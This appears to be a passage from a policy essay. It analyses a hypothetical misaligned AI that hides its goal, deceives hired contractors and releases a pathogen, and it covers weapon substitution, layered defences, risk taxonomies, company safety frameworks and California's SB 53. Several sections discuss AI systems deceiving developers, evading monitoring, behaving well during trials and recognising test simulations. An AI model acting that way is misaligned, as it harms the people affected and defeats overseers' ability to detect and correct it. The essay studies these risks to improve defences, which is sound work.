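Whether removing a weapon prevents deaths seems to depend more on how long the agent's purpose lasts than on whether the agent wants to die or to kill others. Lester also summarizes 17 analyses of gun availability and homicide, and only one clearly found more killings by other means where guns were harder to get. Seven found no effect on gun homicides either, so in those there was no drop in gun killings for other methods to offset. Many homicides begin as quarrels, and someone who loses their temper without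 a gun nearby seldom plans another way to kill.

The AI in the fictional scenario is more like the terrorist group, because its goal persists and nothing in the story suggests that it prefers pathogens for their own sake.

But substitution requires an available alternative as well as a willingness to switch. Terrorists who could no longer hijack planes could use much the same skills and money to kidnap people. An AI system that wanted to kill a tenth of humanity would have far fewer alternatives, and perhaps none within its abilities. So although the hijacking record is good evidence about how persistent agents behave, it is poor evidence about how many adequate weapons exist.

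A planning agent may also substitute something harmless. In the invented event, people are an obstacle to the system's goal, and killing them is one way to remove that obstacle. If mass killing became too difficult, the system might bargain with people or move its project somewhere else. The economists Bandyopadhyay and Sandler make a similar point about terrorists. They explain that governments can try to make peaceful action relatively more attractive, but cite only one empirical study of whether this works. An AI system whose final goal *was* human death would have no peaceful substitute.

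### The arithmetic of several routes

Suppose an AI system has three ways to kill a very large number of people and tries all of them. They succeed with probabilities p1, p2 and p3, and the result of one attempt does not affect the others. All three fail with probability (1 − p1)(1 − p2)(1 − p3), so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)(1 − p3)

The table applies this to two sets of invented numbers.

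| Chance of success by each route | At least one succeeds | After removing the first route | Share of the danger removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 87.5% | 75% | 14% |
| 50%, 2%, 2% | 52% | 4% | 92% |

The first weapon is equally dangerous in both rows, but removing it lowers the total risk by only 12.5 percentage points in the top row, compared with 48 in the bottom row, where that is nearly all the risk. Removing it helps only when the first route would work and the other two would fail. In the other cases where the first route works, another weapon would have been enough by itself, as with the missiles and the pathogen in the forecasting examples.

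Much of the disagreement about biological weapons is about which row is closer to the truth. titotal's view of the coming decades resembles the bottom row, with biology as the one serious route. Manheim's remark that a superintelligence would not be limited by method fits the top row, or a longer version of it.

The formula assumes that the routes are independent, and they seldom would be. Like the abilities on RAND's list, they might all depend on the same thing. Suppose every route works if the system can outwit people, none works if it can't, and the chance that it can is 50 percent. The chance that at least one route works is then 50 percent instead of 87.5 percent, and removing one weapon doesn't change it.

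Closing one route may also raise the chance of success on the others. A route can have a 2 percent chance only because the system puts most of its effort into a better one. Terrorists redirected resources to less guarded targets after governments protected the obvious ones, and an AI system could do the same. The 4 percent in the bottom row would then be too low.

Attempts don't have to happen at the same time, either, and a failed one alerts the defenders. Suppose the system tries its three 50 percent routes one after another, and after each failure people manage to shut it down 60 percent of the time before it can try again. The chance that it eventually succeeds is

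0.5 + (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.62

This is well below 87.5 percent. But if people block one route and the system knows it, the system starts with another, and its chance falls only to 60 percent. The third weapon added little to its chance, because the system would rarely have survived long enough to use it.

The result is very different if the system does not know about the defence and tries the blocked route first. That attempt is certain to fail, and people then have a 60 percent chance of stopping the system. In the other 40 percent of cases it goes on to the remaining two routes, which together give it a 60 percent chance of success, so its overall chance is 24 percent. A barrier may therefore protect people better when the attacker cannot see it, because the failed attempt gives them a chance to stop the attacker. Hijackers could see the metal detectors,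 and an AI system might learn of a biological defence from a government's published plans, though it would have more trouble learning how well the defence worked.

None of this helps if the system can wait until it can use every weapon at once. Defenders then get their first warning when the attack is under way.

### The pathogen in AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how superhuman AI might arrive. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied in July, and Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the reply as *Vitalik’s Response to AI 2027* to add comments. Buterin summarizes the scenario as one in which people build superhuman AI by 2027, leading by 2030 to either utopia, at least from an American perspective, or total annihilation.

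In the bad ending of AI 2027, misaligned AI systems win the trust of governments and build up a vast robot economy. In 2030 they release engineered pathogens that kill almost everyone, and drones kill the survivors. If catastrophes were classified by source, these deaths would count as harm from AI.

It is less clear how much the pathogens affect the outcome. When the AI systems in AI 2027 use them, the systems already control factories, robots and weapons. People have lost by then, because they no longer control the systems. Suppose that at that stage the pathogens have a 95 percent chance of success and a robot attack has a 90 percent chance. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 99.5 percent, and removing the pathogens lowers it to 90 percent.

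A pathogen matters more when it comes earlier in a story, as it does in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Sable, the AI system in the book, had little else to use at that stage, so stopping its pandemic might have given people time to discover the system and shut it down. How much a weapon contributes to the danger can depend on when the AI system uses it as well as on how deadly it is.

Buterin replied that the scenario underrates defences such as cleaner indoor air, rapid detection of new infections, and ways to strengthen the immune system. He thought it gave the leading AI systems enormous new powers of attack while barely improving everyone else's ability to resist. If AI can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, he argued, other AI systems should be able to fit buildings with air filters and sensors by then.

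Buterin argued that people could defend themselves against cyberattacks and extremely persuasive AI as well as pathogens. This makes his argument stronger, because systems that were blocked only from using pathogens could use something else. Moderate defences against every route can also do more than a perfect defence against one. If three independent routes each have a 50 percent chance of success, eliminating one leaves a 75 percent chance that at least one attack succeeds, while reducing all three to 20 percent leaves a 49 percent chance.

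A defender of the scenario could answer that people would rely on AI systems to build and run these defences. In the story, the leading American and Chinese systems reach an agreement at humanity's expense, so the second-best AI is no help. Buterin's argument works much better if at least some powerful systems remain loyal to people, or if people install the defences before AI systems run the economy. Air filters already in a building can work without people having to trust an AI system, though a system that controlled the building could switch them off.

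AI may also help attackers before it helps defenders. Even if every AI system refused to assist with weapons, faster progress in biology would let human scientists make new kinds of pathogen, while filters and vaccines would still take time to manufacture and distribute. Buterin could be right about the technology, but the outcome he expects would not follow if the defences arrived two years too late.

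### Defending the points where harm is done

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more general case for this kind of defence in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and they doubt that developers can prevent misuse mainly by training models to refuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email usually has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Email providers have more information because they can see who is sending what to whom. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences downstream of the model, at the points where somebody would try to do harm.

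Measures such as better cybersecurity and stronger protection of critical infrastructure would help against a misaligned AI as well as a criminal. This is a considerable advantage, because investigators might take months to work out whether an attack was misuse or misalignment, and people would need protection in the meantime.

The coal gas record partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Engineers changed the gas without knowing who was at risk or why, and the change saved many lives. Leaving the source of the danger alone is not enough reason to dismiss a defence.

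The hijacking record suggests that downstream defences are difficult mainly because defenders have to protect many points, while a persistent attacker can look for the weakest. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler contrast defensive measures with offensive ones, such as arresting terrorists or cutting off their money. A defensive measure makes one kind of attack harder, but a successful offensive one leaves the group with fewer resources for every kind. Aligning an AI system, or limiting the computers and money it can use, would similarly reduce the danger from all its weapons.

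Efforts to deal with the source of a threat, rather than its weapons, can also fail. After the United States bombed Libya in April 1986, terrorist attacks on American and British interests jumped for about three months and took around a year to return to their earlier level. A clumsy attempt to restrain a misaligned AI system might likewise prompt it to act sooner than it had planned. People also have no reason to restrain a system they don't know is misaligned, whereas air filters and secure networks would already be in place.

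Narayanan and Kapoor can also reply that they propose guarding more than one point. They think organizations will give AI systems important powers only after the systems have proved reliable in less important work, which should close many routes to harm. Critics who expect superintelligence will say that a deceptive system could behave well throughout that trial period, and that companies may not have decades to run such trials. The dispute is largely about speed. If AI spreads slowly, people can repair each weak point after minor attacks expose it, but if one system becomes vastly more capable within months, it may find several weak points before anyone has fixed the first.

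### Checkpoints before a catastrophe

Some critics of existential risk argue that a superintelligent AI could not threaten humanity until people had let it past several checkpoints. Swoboda and colleagues set out the argument and list five checkpoints. People would have to build the system, give up control of the resources it needs, create a fully automated economy, let it have weapons of mass destruction, and lose the ability to shut it down. The critics conclude that people can prevent the catastrophe, since they can intervene at each checkpoint.

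The psychologist Steven Pinker said that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is "don't build one". Others have argued that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity because, without full automation, it would depend on people for energy and computer chips, much as people depend on plants for oxygen.

An attacker would have to pass every checkpoint, whereas it needs only one of several routes to work. If it had an independent 50 percent chance of passing each of five checkpoints, it would pass all five about 3 percent of the time. Completely blocking any one checkpoint would reduce the danger to zero, and substitution would not be a concern.

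Swoboda and colleagues develop the critics' reply that a superintelligence could bypass most of these checkpoints. Besides breaking into military networks, it could earn money on financial markets and manipulate people into helping it. It might keep copies of itself in many places, so that switching off one computer would achieve nothing. A checkpoint that the system can bypass blocks only one of several routes, so the reasoning about substitution applies again.

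Swoboda and colleagues think the decision whether to build a superintelligence is more promising, because at that point there is no dangerous system that could outwit people. But people would have to recognize that they were about to build something dangerous, and then agree not to. New models have shown abilities that their developers did not predict, and competition gives companies a reason to play down the risks. Swoboda and colleagues point out that no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023. This is discouraging, but companies that refuse to stop over a hypothetical danger might still stop after a serious accident.

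The checkpoints are also unlikely to be independent. A system that has deceived people into giving it control of resources has a good chance of deceiving the same people again. If it has a 50 percent chance of passing the first checkpoint and an 80 percent chance at each later one, it passes all five about 20 percent of the time, more than six times as often as in the independent case. Something like this happens in *AI 2027*, where governments have chances to stop at almost every stage but go on each time because they trust the AI systems or fear falling behind a rival. Such opportunities would exist, as the argument from checkpoints requires, but that is no reason to expect people to take them.

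## Risk catalogues and company safety frameworks: where the case is filed

A company has a chance to stop a dangerous AI system before release, when it tests what the system can do and how it behaves. What the testers look for depends partly on how they classify possible harms. If one team handles weapons and another handles misalignment, each could reasonably expect the other to deal with the hypothetical event in which a misaligned system hires contractors and kills many people with a pathogen. Researchers have published dozens of catalogues of AI risks, and leading AI companies classify the risks again in their own safety frameworks. The category given to the event affects who would have to deal with it.

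### Sorting by who acts

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 earlier catalogues and frameworks. One of its two taxonomies, the causal taxonomy, records whether a person or an AI system caused the harm, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it came before or after the system was deployed. The repository counts a harm as intentional if it was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal.

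The invented event is classified as AI, intentional and post-deployment, because the system expected people to die when it chose a pathogen. The terrorist's attack, in which a person gets an AI system's help with the same pathogen, is classified the same way except that the cause is human, and the weapon doesn't affect either classification.

The definition doesn't specify whose goal counts, though. Someone considering the company's goal could call the deaths unintentional, because nobody there expected them. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether outsiders would apply the categories consistently. They attributed 42 percent of the risks they coded to AI systems and 38 percent to people. They coded the rest as "other" because the cause was unclear or lay in the interaction between people and AI.

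Critch and Tsimerman, who sort by intent to kill, avoid some of this ambiguity by looking for that intent first in states, then in institutions, then in individuals, and then in AI systems. They stop at the first match, so each future gets exactly one heading. The invented event would qualify only if it killed almost everyone. It would then go under AI, since neither the company nor the contractors meant to kill anyone.

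The order of the headings matters when a person and an AI system both aim to kill. If a terrorist tells a system to kill and leaves the details to it, the catastrophe would go under individuals. Critch and Tsimerman also count a catastrophe as intentional when the killer meant to kill only some of the victims. Suppose a government orders AI-controlled drones to attack an invading army, and the system in charge releases a pathogen to end the war, killing nearly everyone. The catastrophe would probably go under states, even if the government never wanted a pathogen. This ordering avoids double counting, but it means that a catastrophe goes under AI systems only when no human intended to kill.

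The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a large expert survey of the evidence, sorts risks into three broad categories: misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. A summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists biological and chemical risks under misuse. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* places possible loss of control under malfunctions, alongside reliability problems. The terrorist's attack is therefore misuse, while the hypothetical case of a misaligned AI doing harm with weapons it builds is a malfunction.

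"Malfunction" is an odd word for that event. The system plans well, hires suitable people and hides its purpose, and only its goal is wrong. The same category includes systems that make up information. Fixing that fault would make a system more useful, but if the system also had a dangerous goal, the fix would make it better at pursuing that goal too.

### Weapon headings that assume a human attacker

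Slattery and colleagues' other classification, the domain taxonomy, has 24 subdomains for hazards and harms. Subdomain 4.2 covers the use of AI to carry out cyberattacks, develop CBRN and other weapons, or cause mass harm. It belongs to the domain for malicious actors and misuse, so the terrorist's attack fits easily. The invented event fits better in the domain for failures of AI systems, under either 7.1 (AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones) or 7.2 (AI with dangerous capabilities), so a biosecurity planner who looked only under 4.2 would miss it.

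Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* also reserves the CBRN heading for harm by malicious people. But a biological weapon also appears under "sudden loss of control", where an AI system causes the harm. In Chin's example, a superintelligent system creates bioweapons, builds drones and wipes out humanity. The system in the invented event is not superintelligent, so it fits this heading only loosely. It fits "gradual loss of control" even less well, because that heading covers slow social changes involving many AI systems.

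The choice of heading changes the remedies. For a biological attack by a person, Chin proposes limits on AI tools for designing biological agents and measures to make a pandemic less likely or less severe. For sudden loss of control, Chin mainly proposes measures at the development stage, such as halting work on a model that comes close to automating AI research. The loss-of-control example also involves a bioweapon, but its remedies don't include defences against pandemics, so a government that planned only from that heading could overlook them.

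Chin treats cyberattacks differently from CBRN attacks. Either a human or an AI system can cause a cyberattack, because AI agents could in theory carry out the whole attack on computers without human help. A biological attack requires physical work, which suggests it would be harder for an AI system to carry out alone. But the system in the invented event pays people to do the physical work without telling them its purpose. Chin's own example of sudden loss of control also assumes that an AI system could somehow manage a biological attack.

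### Sorting by capability

Subdomain 7.2 does not specify the attacker, so it covers both the terrorist's attack and the hypothetical attack by a misaligned AI. This is useful to a developer who wants to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, because doing so helps against either attacker. It is less useful to someone deciding whether to spend money on alignment or on vetting users.

For the invented event, 7.1 is probably the better single heading. An entry under 7.2 would record that the system could make a weapon but not why it made one. The two definitions overlap, since 7.1 includes misaligned systems that use dangerous capabilities to seek power. Slattery and colleagues accept that some risks span several domains, but they coded each risk under the domain that seemed most relevant.

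*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives expert ratings for the 24 subdomains. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran three rounds with 272 experts in late 2025. For risks within their expertise, they divided their probability among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, catastrophic, covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts did this once assuming that organizations and governments add no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that those bodies make cost-effective efforts against them.

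| Category | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new measures | With cost-effective measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities (7.2) | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks (4.2) | 21.0% | 12% |
| AI pursuing conflicting goals (7.1) | about 17% | 9% |

The 17 percent is the remaining 9 percent plus the reported fall of 8 percentage points. Dangerous capabilities ranked first by expected severity, but its lead was negligible. Its average of 3.49 out of 5 matched the averages for weapons and cyberattacks and for competition between AI developers to two decimal places. When all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, more picked weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 percent) than dangerous capabilities (21.6 percent).

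The researchers separated those two categories by whether the harm needs a human attacker. Harm that does belongs under weapons and cyberattacks, while harm that could result from misuse, misalignment or an accident belongs under dangerous capabilities. They admit that the categories overlap in practice, and that an AI system that helps to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. The 21.5 percent may therefore include the risk of terrorist attacks and of disasters that cost a great deal of money but kill nobody, so it is not an estimate of how likely misaligned AI systems are to use weapons.

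Adding the rows also doesn't give a total. For a single forecaster who held the three probabilities in the middle column, the chance of at least one such catastrophe could be anywhere from 21.5 percent (if every catastrophe in the two less likely categories also belonged to the most likely one) to 59.5 percent (if no two could happen together). The researchers did not ask for this probability, and they warn that catastrophes in different categories are probably correlated.

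### Two arguments for one event

AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* sorts reasons for worry rather than harms. One is the argument from catastrophic tools, in which the danger comes from other technologies that AI helps to develop and spread. Another is the argument from "competent non-aligned agents". In this argument, people will build AI systems that pursue goals autonomously, fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and make the systems competent enough to gain power. AI systems would then control the future.

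The invented event could illustrate either argument, though it fits the agent argument better. AI Impacts warns that its arguments often do not describe independent scenarios, and that some describe the same route to the same catastrophe using different concepts. Assigning each argument a probability and adding them up would therefore repeat the double-counting mistake.

The agent argument also helps answer an objection to the tools argument. AI Impacts records the objection that inventing a catastrophic technology may not make its use very likely. People have had nuclear weapons for decades and mostly refrained from using them. But this restraint is little comfort if a misaligned AI develops the weapon because it intends to use it.

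One version of the tools argument is especially close to the invented event. AI Impacts points out that large projects have so far needed many people's labor, which makes mass killing difficult because most people refuse to take part. AI could do the work instead. The system in the invented event still needs workers, but it deceives them to avoid their likely refusal. AI Impacts notes that the argument identifies an effect but not its strength, which depends partly on how long someone could employ contractors on such a project before one of them became suspicious.

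### How three companies divide the tests

A catalogue has no direct consequences for a model, but a company's safety framework commits the company to certain steps when a model reaches a given level of danger. Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels", which it sets by identifying the main ways a model could cause severe harm and the minimum capabilities the model would need for each. Version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, had separate sets of levels for misuse, automated AI research and misalignment, and it put CBRN weapons under misuse.

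In April, the company replaced this with version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026). *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, explains that the framework now covers two broad types of risk. The first is misuse, which still includes CBRN weapons, along with cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The second groups misalignment with automated AI research. That pairing makes some sense, because a misaligned system that helped to build its successors might pass on its goals, but it leaves misalignment and weapons in different groups.

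Anthropic divides its tests in a similar way under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which reached version 3 in February 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports its tests of Claude Opus 4.8, lists chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and high-stakes misalignment as separate areas. A model can get quite different results in each. *Overview*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that this model did not cross Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons because it lacked the open-ended scientific reasoning needed to develop them. Anthropic judged the model's misalignment risk to be very low, but higher than that of any previous model.

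Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Misalignment is not one of them, perhaps because it concerns a model's aims rather than its abilities. OpenAI does mention that self-improvement could create new challenges for human control. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company tracks a capability if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. A misaligned system with a pathogen could meet most of these conditions, but the risk would be difficult to measure because nobody has a reliable way to measure a hidden goal.

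OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with laws on advanced AI. It has categories for both CBRN and loss of control, so the invented event has an obvious place there, unlike in the *Preparedness Framework*.

The table gives the most natural heading for each attack. The expert survey is not in it because it used Slattery and colleagues' subdomains.

| Scheme | Sorted mainly by | Terrorist's attack | Invented event |
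| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slattery and colleagues, causal taxonomy | Who caused the harm, and whether they expected it | Human, intentional | AI, intentional |
| Slattery and colleagues, domain taxonomy | Type of hazard or harm | Weapons and cyberattacks | Conflicting goals, or dangerous capabilities |
| Critch and Tsimerman (if almost everyone died) | Who intended to kill | Individuals | AI |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Whether a person meant harm | Misuse | Malfunctions |
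| Chin | Type of catastrophe | CBRN | Sudden loss of control (a loose fit) |
| AI Impacts | Line of argument | Catastrophic tools | Competent non-aligned agents |
| Google DeepMind | Route to severe harm | Misuse | Misalignment |
| Anthropic | Area of testing | Chemical and biological weapons | High-stakes misalignment |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Capability | Biological and chemical | Biological and chemical, if anywhere |

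Nearly every scheme separates the two attacks even though the weapon is the same. This is some evidence that people who work on AI risk consider the source of an attack more important than the weapon. But the schemes were all written to list dangers from AI, so there was little reason to use the pathogen as the main heading.

### Whether the case falls between two assessments

Separate tests could miss the invented event. For example, one team might approve a model that knows a lot about pathogens because it reliably refuses to help users make them. Another team might approve it because they find no sign of unintended goals. Nobody checks what the model could do with its knowledge if the second team were wrong.

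In principle, a broad enough assessment of misalignment solves this, because it would cover the invented event as one of the ways a misaligned system could do harm. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 has roughly this scope. It covers autonomous actions by the model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, and excludes threats in which intentional harm by people plays a central role. The contractors in the invented event intend no harm, so the report's scope includes the event, whatever the weapon. Anthropic concluded that the overall risk was very low but not negligible.

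The people who assess misalignment still need to know what the weapons team found. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 1 percent chance of having a dangerous goal that its testers missed. If the model knows little about weapons, such a goal might lead to mass deaths 1 percent of the time, for an overall risk of 1 in 10,000. The next model has the same chance of a hidden goal but knows much more biology, so the goal might lead to mass deaths 20 percent of the time. The overall risk is now 1 in 500, twenty times as high. A team that studied only the models' goals would miss this increase, because the chance of a hidden goal is the same in both.

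Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) assessed the model's goals and capabilities by comparing it with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. Opus 5 was not more capable overall and showed no new concerning alignment properties. If neither its goals nor its capabilities are more dangerous than Fable 5's, their combination shouldn't be either. But the comparison has to hold for weapons in particular, because a model that is no more capable overall could still be better at biology. The argument also depends on the earlier judgment about Fable 5 being right.

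OpenAI's framework has a more visible gap, because it seems to connect dangerous capability with misalignment for cyberattacks but not for biological ones. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, when a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry, OpenAI has to tighten security and, if it offers the model to outsiders, add safeguards against misuse. The same rules apply to cybersecurity, but there OpenAI probably also has to add safeguards against misalignment if it uses the model widely inside the company.

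There is a reasonable case for starting with cyberattacks, since a model running on a company's computers can attack other computers directly but would need people or robots to make a pathogen. That argument weakens as companies let AI systems spend money and hire people. A company that used a model only internally would have no outside users to guard against, so for biology the High level would add little beyond tighter security. Security controls can make the model harder to steal, but they may not stop the model from misusing the access it already has.

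The test is more helpful here than the safeguards. As quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the High level for biology and chemistry requires "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. This resembles the but-for test, because it compares what a novice could do with the model and without it. No novice in the invented event wants a weapon, but a model that could guide an amateur through the work could probably guide contractors too. A model that reaches the High level is therefore a warning about a misaligned system as well as about terrorists. The usual safeguard, training the model to refuse dangerous requests, would help mainly against the terrorists.

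OpenAI may change these rules. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework after its model Astra came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks. New monitoring was adding about 20 percent to the computing power required. Monitoring is a promising way to narrow the gap because it can detect steps towards a weapon without establishing whether a user or the model had the idea.

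A company could also test directly for the combination of dangerous knowledge and misalignment. Once its weapons team had found dangerous knowledge in a model, testers could give the model a long simulated project in which a weapon would help it succeed, then see whether it worked towards one without being asked and whether the company's monitoring caught it. Seeing the model do this would be very informative, and tests of biological knowledge or general honesty might not reveal it. Passing the test would give only limited reassurance, since a deceptive model might recognize the simulation and wait.

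An attack involving both a misaligned AI and a malicious person could be harder to classify than the invented event. Shah and colleagues' example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person involves an escape, but such a system could just as well recruit someone to release a pathogen. That attack could fall outside the scope of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 because the person's intentional harm would be central. It also would not quite fit a threshold based on help to novices, since the model would have approached the person, who might be an expert. A company that tests separately for misuse and misalignment would have to assign the case explicitly to one team or have both cover it.

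## California, New York and the European Union: what the legal texts count

Companies no longer decide entirely for themselves which dangers to assess. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, and the European Union has a code that companies can follow to comply with its AI Act. All four texts cover both loss of control and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their drafters mainly had to settle what a developer must assess and report, which didn't require deciding whether to class a disaster as an AI disaster or a biological one.

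### California's definition

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. It applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its central term is "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the act in a database of AI laws, gives the definition. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must be a risk that the developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a model "will materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does any of three things:

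- It gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon (the weapons clause).
- It acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and what it does is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it (the crime clause).
- It evades the control of its developer or user (the control clause).

Because meeting any one of these clauses is enough, a regulator doesn't have to decide whether to attribute an incident to the AI system or to the weapon. An incident that meets two clauses is still counted once.

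Under the act, a large developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A large developer that breaks these rules can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek.

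If the hypothetical event happened, the state could use these penalties to punish a large company for hiding it or for ignoring its own framework, but not for the deaths themselves. The victims' families would have to sue under other law, such as negligence.

### The invented event under each clause

If the system is a frontier model and the pathogen kills more than 50 people, the crime clause fits best. A person who planned the release, hired contractors and hid the purpose from them would be guilty of murder. The contractors are human, but they can hardly oversee work when they don't know what it is. A manager at the company who approved the system's invoices without reading them did not meaningfully supervise it, but this is harder to say of a manager who read every order and missed the pattern, and the act does not define "meaningful".

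The weapons clause probably applies too. It does not require the person helped to know about or want the weapon, so the system's instructions to its contractors could count as assistance. But "assistance" usually means help with someone else's project, and this project is the system's own. If the system had used an automated laboratory instead of contractors, it would have had nobody to assist, and the clause might not apply even though the deaths came from a biological weapon.

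Whether the event satisfies the control clause depends on what control means. The company could have shut the system down at any time if it had known of the goal. The clause could cover any system that secretly runs a project of its own, or only one that resists correction or copies itself elsewhere. The act's list of critical safety incidents separates a loss of control that causes death or injury from a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, which suggests that the drafters did not regard every deception as a loss of control.

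The table applies the three clauses to some variations, each with more than 50 deaths.

| Case | Weapons clause | Crime clause | Control clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented event | Probably | Yes | Arguably |
| Misaligned system kills with ordinary drones | No | Yes | Arguably |
| Terrorist releases a pathogen with expert help from an AI system | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Terrorist tells a system to kill, and it chooses and arranges a pathogen attack | Yes | Probably | Probably not |
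| Terrorist plants a conventional bomb with expert help from an AI system | No | No | Probably not |

When an AI system kills on its own initiative, the weapon makes little difference to whether the act covers the case, but when a person kills with an AI system's help, coverage depends on the weapon. Under this definition, a developer has to assess the risk that its model will help someone make a pathogen, but not the risk that it will help someone bomb a stadium. There is a reasonable case for this distinction, since CBRN weapons could kill far more people and the expertise is scarcer.

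The type of weapon can also matter because the final text requires the harm to come from a "single incident". MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes an earlier draft that required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries but allowed them to come from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". If a misaligned system killed 20 people in each of six cities over a year, the draft could have counted all 120 deaths together as one scheme. Under the final text, a company could argue that there were six incidents, each below the threshold. If the same system instead released a pathogen once and the disease killed 120 people over a year, that would presumably be one incident.

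A risk can be foreseeable in general even if nobody has noticed it in a particular model. This counts against a company that might argue it could not have foreseen the invented event because nobody there knew about the goal. The legislature's findings in SB 53 mention concern about "malicious uses and malfunctions", with loss of control as an example. Even if the company won this argument, it might still have to report the event, because a loss of control that causes a single death or injury is a critical safety incident whether or not anyone foresaw it.

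### Putting a human in the AI system's place

A court cannot convict an AI system of murder, so the invented event had no murderer in criminal law. The crime clause avoids this difficulty by classifying the conduct as if a human had committed it. This comparison only identifies the kind of harm that the developer must plan for, so nobody has to treat the AI system as a legal person or find it guilty.

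The clause does not entirely remove the question of what the system was trying to do, because murder depends on a state of mind as well as an act. Someone who posts a parcel containing a pathogen may be a murderer if he knows what is in it, but has committed no crime if he reasonably believes it is tea. To apply the clause, a court would need to decide which facts about the AI system to attribute to the imagined human. Outward behavior alone would not distinguish the two senders. If the court also included what the system had worked out and what it was aiming at, investigators would need evidence of both from its records and behavior. The invented event is a fairly easy case here because the system took trouble to conceal its purpose.

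The false missile warning is harder to classify. A human analyst who honestly misread the data would not be guilty of murder, so the same mistake by an AI system falls outside the crime clause. A system that sent the false warning on purpose, to start a war, might fall within it. SB 53 also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, so the warning might not count in either case if the American military were using the system.

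The clause also leaves a gap for deaths caused by carelessness. If an AI system running a chemical plant ignored a warning and caused a leak that killed 60 people, a human in its place might be guilty of manslaughter. Manslaughter is not one of the listed crimes, though very extreme recklessness can amount to murder. The clause therefore fits a misaligned AI system that kills as part of a plan better than one that kills through incompetence.

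### How much contribution is enough

SB 53 does not define "materially contribute". In ordinary English, the phrase suggests a contribution that is more than trivial but need not be the only or main cause. California courts use a similar test in negligence cases, where they tell juries that a "substantial factor" in causing harm must be more than remote or trivial. A court might apply that test to SB 53, but the act does not require it to.

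The phrase is probably easier to satisfy than the but-for test. Suppose a terrorist group has a 10 percent chance of carrying out a pathogen attack without AI, and a model's help raises this to 12 percent. If the help never turns a success into a failure, only 2 in every 12 successful attacks, or about 17 percent, would have failed without it. Nobody could then show that a particular successful attack would probably have failed without the model. But if the attackers had relied on the model for months, a court could still find that it had contributed materially. If the help had raised the chance from 10 to 40 percent, 75 percent of successful attacks would have failed without it, and both tests would lead to the same result.

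In the hypothetical event, the AI system ran the whole project, so there is little doubt that it contributed. It is harder to prove that a model contributed to the terrorist's attack, especially when the same knowledge was public. SB 53 excludes the risk from information a model gives its users if the public could already get it "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, the act's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model. OpenAI made a similar point about the shooting at Florida State University, saying that ChatGPT had given answers available from public sources.

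Much would depend on what counts as a similar form. A model might take 200 facts from 200 published papers, discard the ones that don't matter and put the rest in order for a beginner, producing a guide that was not itself public. A developer would say that the model had added nothing new, since every fact was already public. The attorney general would answer that choosing and ordering the facts was the expert help that the weapons clause covers. The attorney general's argument seems stronger to the extent that experts are valuable for knowing which facts matter.

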